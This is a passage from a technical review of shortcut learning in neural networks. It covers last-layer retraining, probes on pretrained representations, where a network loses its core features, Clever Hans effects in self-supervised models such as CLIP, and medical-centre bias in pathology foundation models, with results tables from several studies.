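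Raw waveforms have an advantage on In-the-Wild, but an EER of 34% is far too high for practical use, and fakes from newer voice generators can be harder to detect. *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025) tested four raw-waveform detectors trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data. On fakes from FastSpeech2, an older system, their EERs ranged from 14% to 49%. On two recent systems, MaskGCT and FireRedTTS-1S, all four did worse than guessing, with EERs of 54–71%. The benchmark included no detectors with hand-engineered features, so it doesn't show whether those would have done better.

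Many developers now use pretrained representations rather than raw signals or hand-engineered features alone. According to *Component-Level Ensemble Fusion for Speech and Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection* (2026), the best recent detectors increasingly rely on representations pretrained on large speech collections, which developers hope will transfer better to unfamiliar fakes.

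## Whether pretrained representations avoid shortcuts

Pretraining usually uses far more varied data than one hospital can supply, so developers hope that a classifier built on a pretrained representation will rely less on artefacts. The EEG tests gave little support for this, since pretraining barely changed how much accuracy the networks lost when the spectral background was removed.

Let *z* = *g*(*x*) be a network's representation of an input *x*. A linear classifier applied to *z* can miss the core feature for two reasons. First, *z* may not contain the feature, in which case no choice of weights will help. Second, *z* may contain the feature while the classifier's weights favour a shortcut. A developer then only has to change those weights, which takes much less compute than training a new network.

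### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of most deep networks is a linear classifier that takes the representation below it as input. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this fact to test whether a network's representation lacks the core feature or its last layer fails to use it. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with one fitted on a small balanced dataset in which the shortcut did not predict the label, keeping the rest of the network fixed. If the network now does well where the shortcut is misleading, its representation must have contained the core feature.

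The table gives accuracy before and after retraining. MNLI is short for MultiNLI, the inference dataset in which words like "no" hint at a contradiction.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
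| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On three of the four datasets, the worst-group results were within about 1.5 percentage points of those from group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network and needs shortcut labels for every training example. On MultiNLI, group DRO was 3 points better.

All these networks had been pretrained on general photographs or text, so the bird classifier may have been able to recognise birds before it was trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

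When the top digit always matched the label, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. Yet a new last layer restored high accuracy for the digits and the clothes. For cars and trucks, this worked only if the original training data included exceptions to the shortcut, though 1% was enough. Gradient starvation and simplicity bias can therefore make a network ignore a complex feature even when its representation contains that feature.

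Retraining the last layer had much less effect on a network's preference for texture. When the researchers retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in random styles, its shape bias rose from 21.4% to only 34.0%, compared with 81% for a network trained entirely on such images. The original representation may have encoded shape too weakly for a new last layer to make full use of it.

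### What a gain or a failure means

A retrained last layer can do better on the worst group without having switched to the core feature. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, in *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, found that in some cases a significant part of the gain came from balancing the classes. In CelebA, for example, about 15% of the people are blond. Training on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people makes a classifier more likely to answer "blond" for everyone, including blond men, even if it still uses gender. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* discusses the further puzzle that retraining can help even when the new data are as unbalanced as the old.

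A skin cancer study shows why one should look at every group. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, used photographs in which 47% of the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, appeared with a coloured patch. For the test, they inserted patches into pictures of malignant lesions. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 before and after they retrained its last layer on balanced data.

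| Lesion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 92% | 81% |
| Benign, patch | 99% | 99% |
| Malignant, no patch | 57% | 75% |
| Malignant, patch | 37% | 51% |

The retrained network classified more lesions as malignant, which improved accuracy on the worst group. But the patch still shifted its predictions towards "benign", and the accuracy gap between malignant lesions with and without a patch grew from 20 to 24 percentage points. Kirichenko and colleagues' full procedure, with settings tuned for the worst group, raised that group's accuracy to 71%.

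Le and colleagues argue that even the full procedure does not remove the shortcut. They used attribution maps to measure how much of each unit's attribution fell on the patch. The average was 0.40 before retraining and 0.39 afterwards, although the new layer used only 20% of its inputs. This is weak evidence, because attribution maps can be misleading and because a classifier's output can be independent of the patch even when the units it uses respond to it. For example, if one unit responds to malignancy plus the patch, *m* + *p*, and another responds to the patch alone, *p*, a classifier that subtracts the second from the first gets *m*.

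Retraining can also fail when the representation does contain the core feature. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of skin photographs and a ResNet-50 with a worst-group accuracy of 33.5%. Retraining the last layer with 200 labelled images from each of the four groups raised this accuracy to 73.0%, but retraining with only 25 images per group lowered it to 20.6%. The representation consists of 2,048 numbers, so 100 images are far too few to determine which of them to use.

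Their own method changes the representation and keeps the original last layer. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites *z* as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs *z* from that list. Each number tends to correspond to a single visual property. They set to zero the 1% of numbers that correlated most strongly with the patch, reconstructed *z*, and passed it to the last layer. With 25 images per group, worst-group accuracy rose to 74.9%, so the original representation must already have contained the core feature. The method worked less well on AlexNet, an older network, where last-layer retraining did better once there were 100 or more labelled images per group.

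A core feature can also be present in a network's earlier layers but missing from its last representation. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets. If last-layer retraining fails, an earlier layer may therefore still contain the missing feature.

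### Ten fixed representations and a planted texture

These studies started with networks already trained on the biased data. Park and colleagues tested whether a classifier would learn a shortcut if its representation came from elsewhere and stayed fixed. They gave each handwritten digit one of ten textures and varied how often the texture matched the digit. They then trained a linear classifier on each of ten fixed representations to recognise the digits.

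The table gives averages over ten representations. One was the raw pixels, and two came from untrained networks with random weights. Five came from standard pretrained image networks: two ResNets, a newer convolutional network called ConvNeXt, and two transformers. The last two came from DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions. In the conflict test, the texture belonged to a different digit from the one shown.

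| Texture matches digit in training | Accuracy, matching test | Accuracy, conflict test | Answers that follow the texture, conflict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.617 | 0.589 | 0.051 |
| 50% | 0.861 | 0.505 | 0.174 |
| 75% | 0.912 | 0.383 | 0.313 |
| 100% | 0.987 | 0.005 | 0.975 |

The average in the bottom row is 0.005 over ten representations, so none of them can have scored much above 0.05. Neither DINOv2 nor OpenCLIP therefore protected the classifier against a texture that always predicted the correct label.

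Missing information can't explain the failure, because classifiers trained on the same representations got 59% of the conflict images right when the texture was uninformative. When the texture predicted the label perfectly, as position did in the star-and-moon images, nothing in the training data favoured the core feature over the shortcut.

If a freshly trained linear classifier, often called a probe, succeeds when the shortcut is uninformative, the representation contains the core feature in a form that a linear classifier can read. If the probe fails, the feature may be absent or present in a more complicated form, or there may have been too few examples. A probe that follows a shortcut does not show that the pretrained network relied on that shortcut during its own training. In this experiment, a probe trained on raw pixels, which have no training history, also followed the texture.

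A successful probe does not show that pretraining taught the network the feature. Park and colleagues warn against ranking the representations, because raw pixels and untrained networks can do well on simple tasks. But they found that the conflict score when the texture was uninformative depended on how easily a linear classifier could recover the digit's shape from the representation.

Pretraining seems more useful when the shortcut has exceptions. The researchers repeated the experiment with textures laid over CIFAR-10 photographs, using raw pixels and six pretrained representations. When the texture matched the object in half of the training images, 50.8% of answers in the conflict test followed the object and 18.3% followed the texture, compared with 15.4% and 55.8% for networks trained from scratch on the same kind of images. With a probe on one pretrained transformer, 72.5% of answers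 followed the object and 8.9% followed the texture.

This is the report's most direct comparison between end-to-end models and fixed representations, but it is uneven. The pretrained networks had learned from far more photographs, many of similar objects, so the core feature was much easier for the probes to use. The probes' advantage also shrank when the texture was perfectly predictive, and only 11.4% of their answers followed the object. Making the texture fainter raised this share to 28.2%, and making it stronger lowered it to 7.8%.

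### Where a network loses the core feature

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. They divided each of four kinds of pretrained network into six blocks of layers, the last being the final linear layer. They then trained the networks further on "clean" data, where the shortcut did not predict the label, and on "skewed" data, where it matched the label in almost every image. They also trained hybrids in which some blocks learned from clean data and the others from skewed data, and they tested all the networks on clean data.

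The hybrids allow two measurements for the early blocks:

forgetting = error with early blocks skewed and later blocks clean − error with all blocks clean,

encoding = error with all blocks skewed − error with early blocks clean and later blocks skewed.

Forgetting is the part of the increase in error that remains when the later blocks learn from clean data, and encoding is the part that disappears when the early blocks learn from clean data. The researchers expressed both as a share of the total increase and calculated how much each successive block added.

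On Waterbirds, for example, a ResNet-18 had an error of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. The first five blocks accounted for about 33% of this 16.1-point increase and the final layer for 67%. With the first five blocks trained on skewed data and the final layer on clean data, the error would therefore have been about 7.4% (2.1 + 0.33 · 16.1). Across all the networks and datasets in the main comparison, the final layer's share was 67–88%.

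When the final layer causes the damage, the core feature is still in the representation but gets too little weight, so "forgetting" is a slightly misleading name. This accounted for most of the damage in these experiments, which helps explain why last-layer retraining often works. The other 12–33% arose before the final layer, so retraining that layer could not repair it.

The networks encoded the shortcut almost entirely before the final layer, but the position varied. When the shortcut was a watermark in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, the second and third blocks of a small transformer contributed 80%. When it was a person's gender in a hair-colour task, the fifth block contributed 59–65% in all four networks. The researchers' summary that shallow layers mainly encode the shortcut fits the watermark result better than the gender result.

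In the watermark experiment, no single block was responsible for the increase in error. Training any one block on skewed data and the rest on clean data produced at most a tenth of the full increase. Freezing or retraining a fixed set of layers is therefore unlikely to work for every network and shortcut.

The same measurements show that a good representation can protect the final layer. On Waterbirds, when the first five blocks of the ResNet-18 had learned from clean data, training the final layer on skewed data barely raised the error. Those blocks had learned the same task without the shortcut, so they would be expected to emphasise birds over backgrounds. In Park and colleagues' digit experiment, classifiers on fixed representations followed the texture, but those representations came from other tasks or from no training, and the texture had no exceptions. Pretraining on general data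 does not necessarily make the core feature of a later task prominent.

### Shortcuts learned without labels

Many networks are pretrained without labels, so they can't learn a shortcut to a label at that stage, but they can learn to emphasise properties that later become shortcuts. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for this in several well-known networks in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*.

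They first built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a network trained to match medical images with their captions. All the positive X-rays came from a public collection on GitHub and most of the negative ones came from the NIH, a mismatch similar to the one DeGrave and colleagues found in the detectors they examined. The detector's balanced accuracy was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the GitHub images, where it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases. This rate is imprecise because it represents only about 10 of 25 images.

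To find the cause, the researchers examined which parts of two images made their representations similar. They measured similarity by multiplying the two representations entry by entry and adding up the products, then traced the total back to pairs of image regions. In the published examples, two COVID-19 X-rays had similar representations largely because both had text on them. This suggests that the representation made the text prominent, but a classifier trained on such mismatched data might have learned to recognise the source anyway.

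CLIP, the general-purpose network from which PubMedCLIP was made, also learned from captioned images. In an experiment that gives stronger evidence, the researchers trained classifiers on four representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck, then added to every test image a logo like those on many of the garbage-truck pictures.

| Representation | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, logo added |
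|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| CLIP, text-sensitive features removed | 85.2% | 85.0% |

The logo had almost no effect on the other three networks, so the edit itself did not make the trucks hard to recognise. Removing the most text-responsive features from an early layer of CLIP nearly eliminated the drop. Written words in a picture often help to match it with its caption, which probably explains why CLIP represents them so strongly.

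SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different weakness. They learn by giving similar representations to two altered crops of the same picture. If an angler stands in the middle holding a fish, the angler is likely to appear in both crops, so the network can match the crops without representing the fish. On a task with 16 kinds of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins when the test set had balanced classes and only pictures with people. The network trained with labels lost 2.0 points.

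Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such shortcuts come more from the pretraining method than from the data. The explanations above make this plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different images than the other models, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

The problem also affects defect detection in manufactured products. PatchCore compares a pretrained network's features for each part of a photograph with those of faultless products. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 when the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs. The new method removed fine pixel noise that had contributed to the detector's scores. Blurring all images slightly before analysis raised the F1 score to 0.97 with the old method and 0.96 with the new one.

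### Pathology models that recognise the hospital

Pathology foundation models are networks pretrained on large collections of microscope images of tissue. Their representations retain differences in how laboratories prepare, stain and scan tissue. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 small images from five medical centres and five types of cancer. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar representations and calculated

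robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre,

adding up each count over all images first. If 30 of the 50 neighbours typically share an image's cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.74, and a linear classifier could identify the centre from its representation with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for the cancer type.

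De Jong and colleagues also examined errors to find out whether predictions depended on the centre. They used a classifier that gives each image the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. When it was wrong, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the image. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

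This is good evidence that the centre caused many of the errors, but it applies to a classifier that has to use the whole representation. A linear classifier could learn to give little weight to the parts that encode the centre if centre and diagnosis were not associated in its training data.

In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) compared 20 pathology foundation models and found weaknesses in all of them. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, the hospital a tissue sample came from could be identified from the models' representations with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently classified clearly malignant tissue as normal because the tissue came from a hospital it had associated with healthy samples.

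The choice of representation still matters. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that in Kömen and colleagues' comparison, models with more training data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692). *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) introduces another measure of how far biology outweighs such influences in a representation. Across 20 models, it closely tracked how much classifiers built on the models' representations relied on shortcuts. Developers can therefore use it to compare representations before training a classifier, and this may be more useful than using the general-purpose detectors that disagreed about chest X-rays.

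Kömen and colleagues also tried to remove the hospital's influence without retraining the models, by standardising the stain colours and correcting the representations. Even together, these steps did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) instead trains the models further on matched images that differ in stain or scanner. These pairs are much like shortcut counterfactuals, except that a laboratory makes them instead of a generator.
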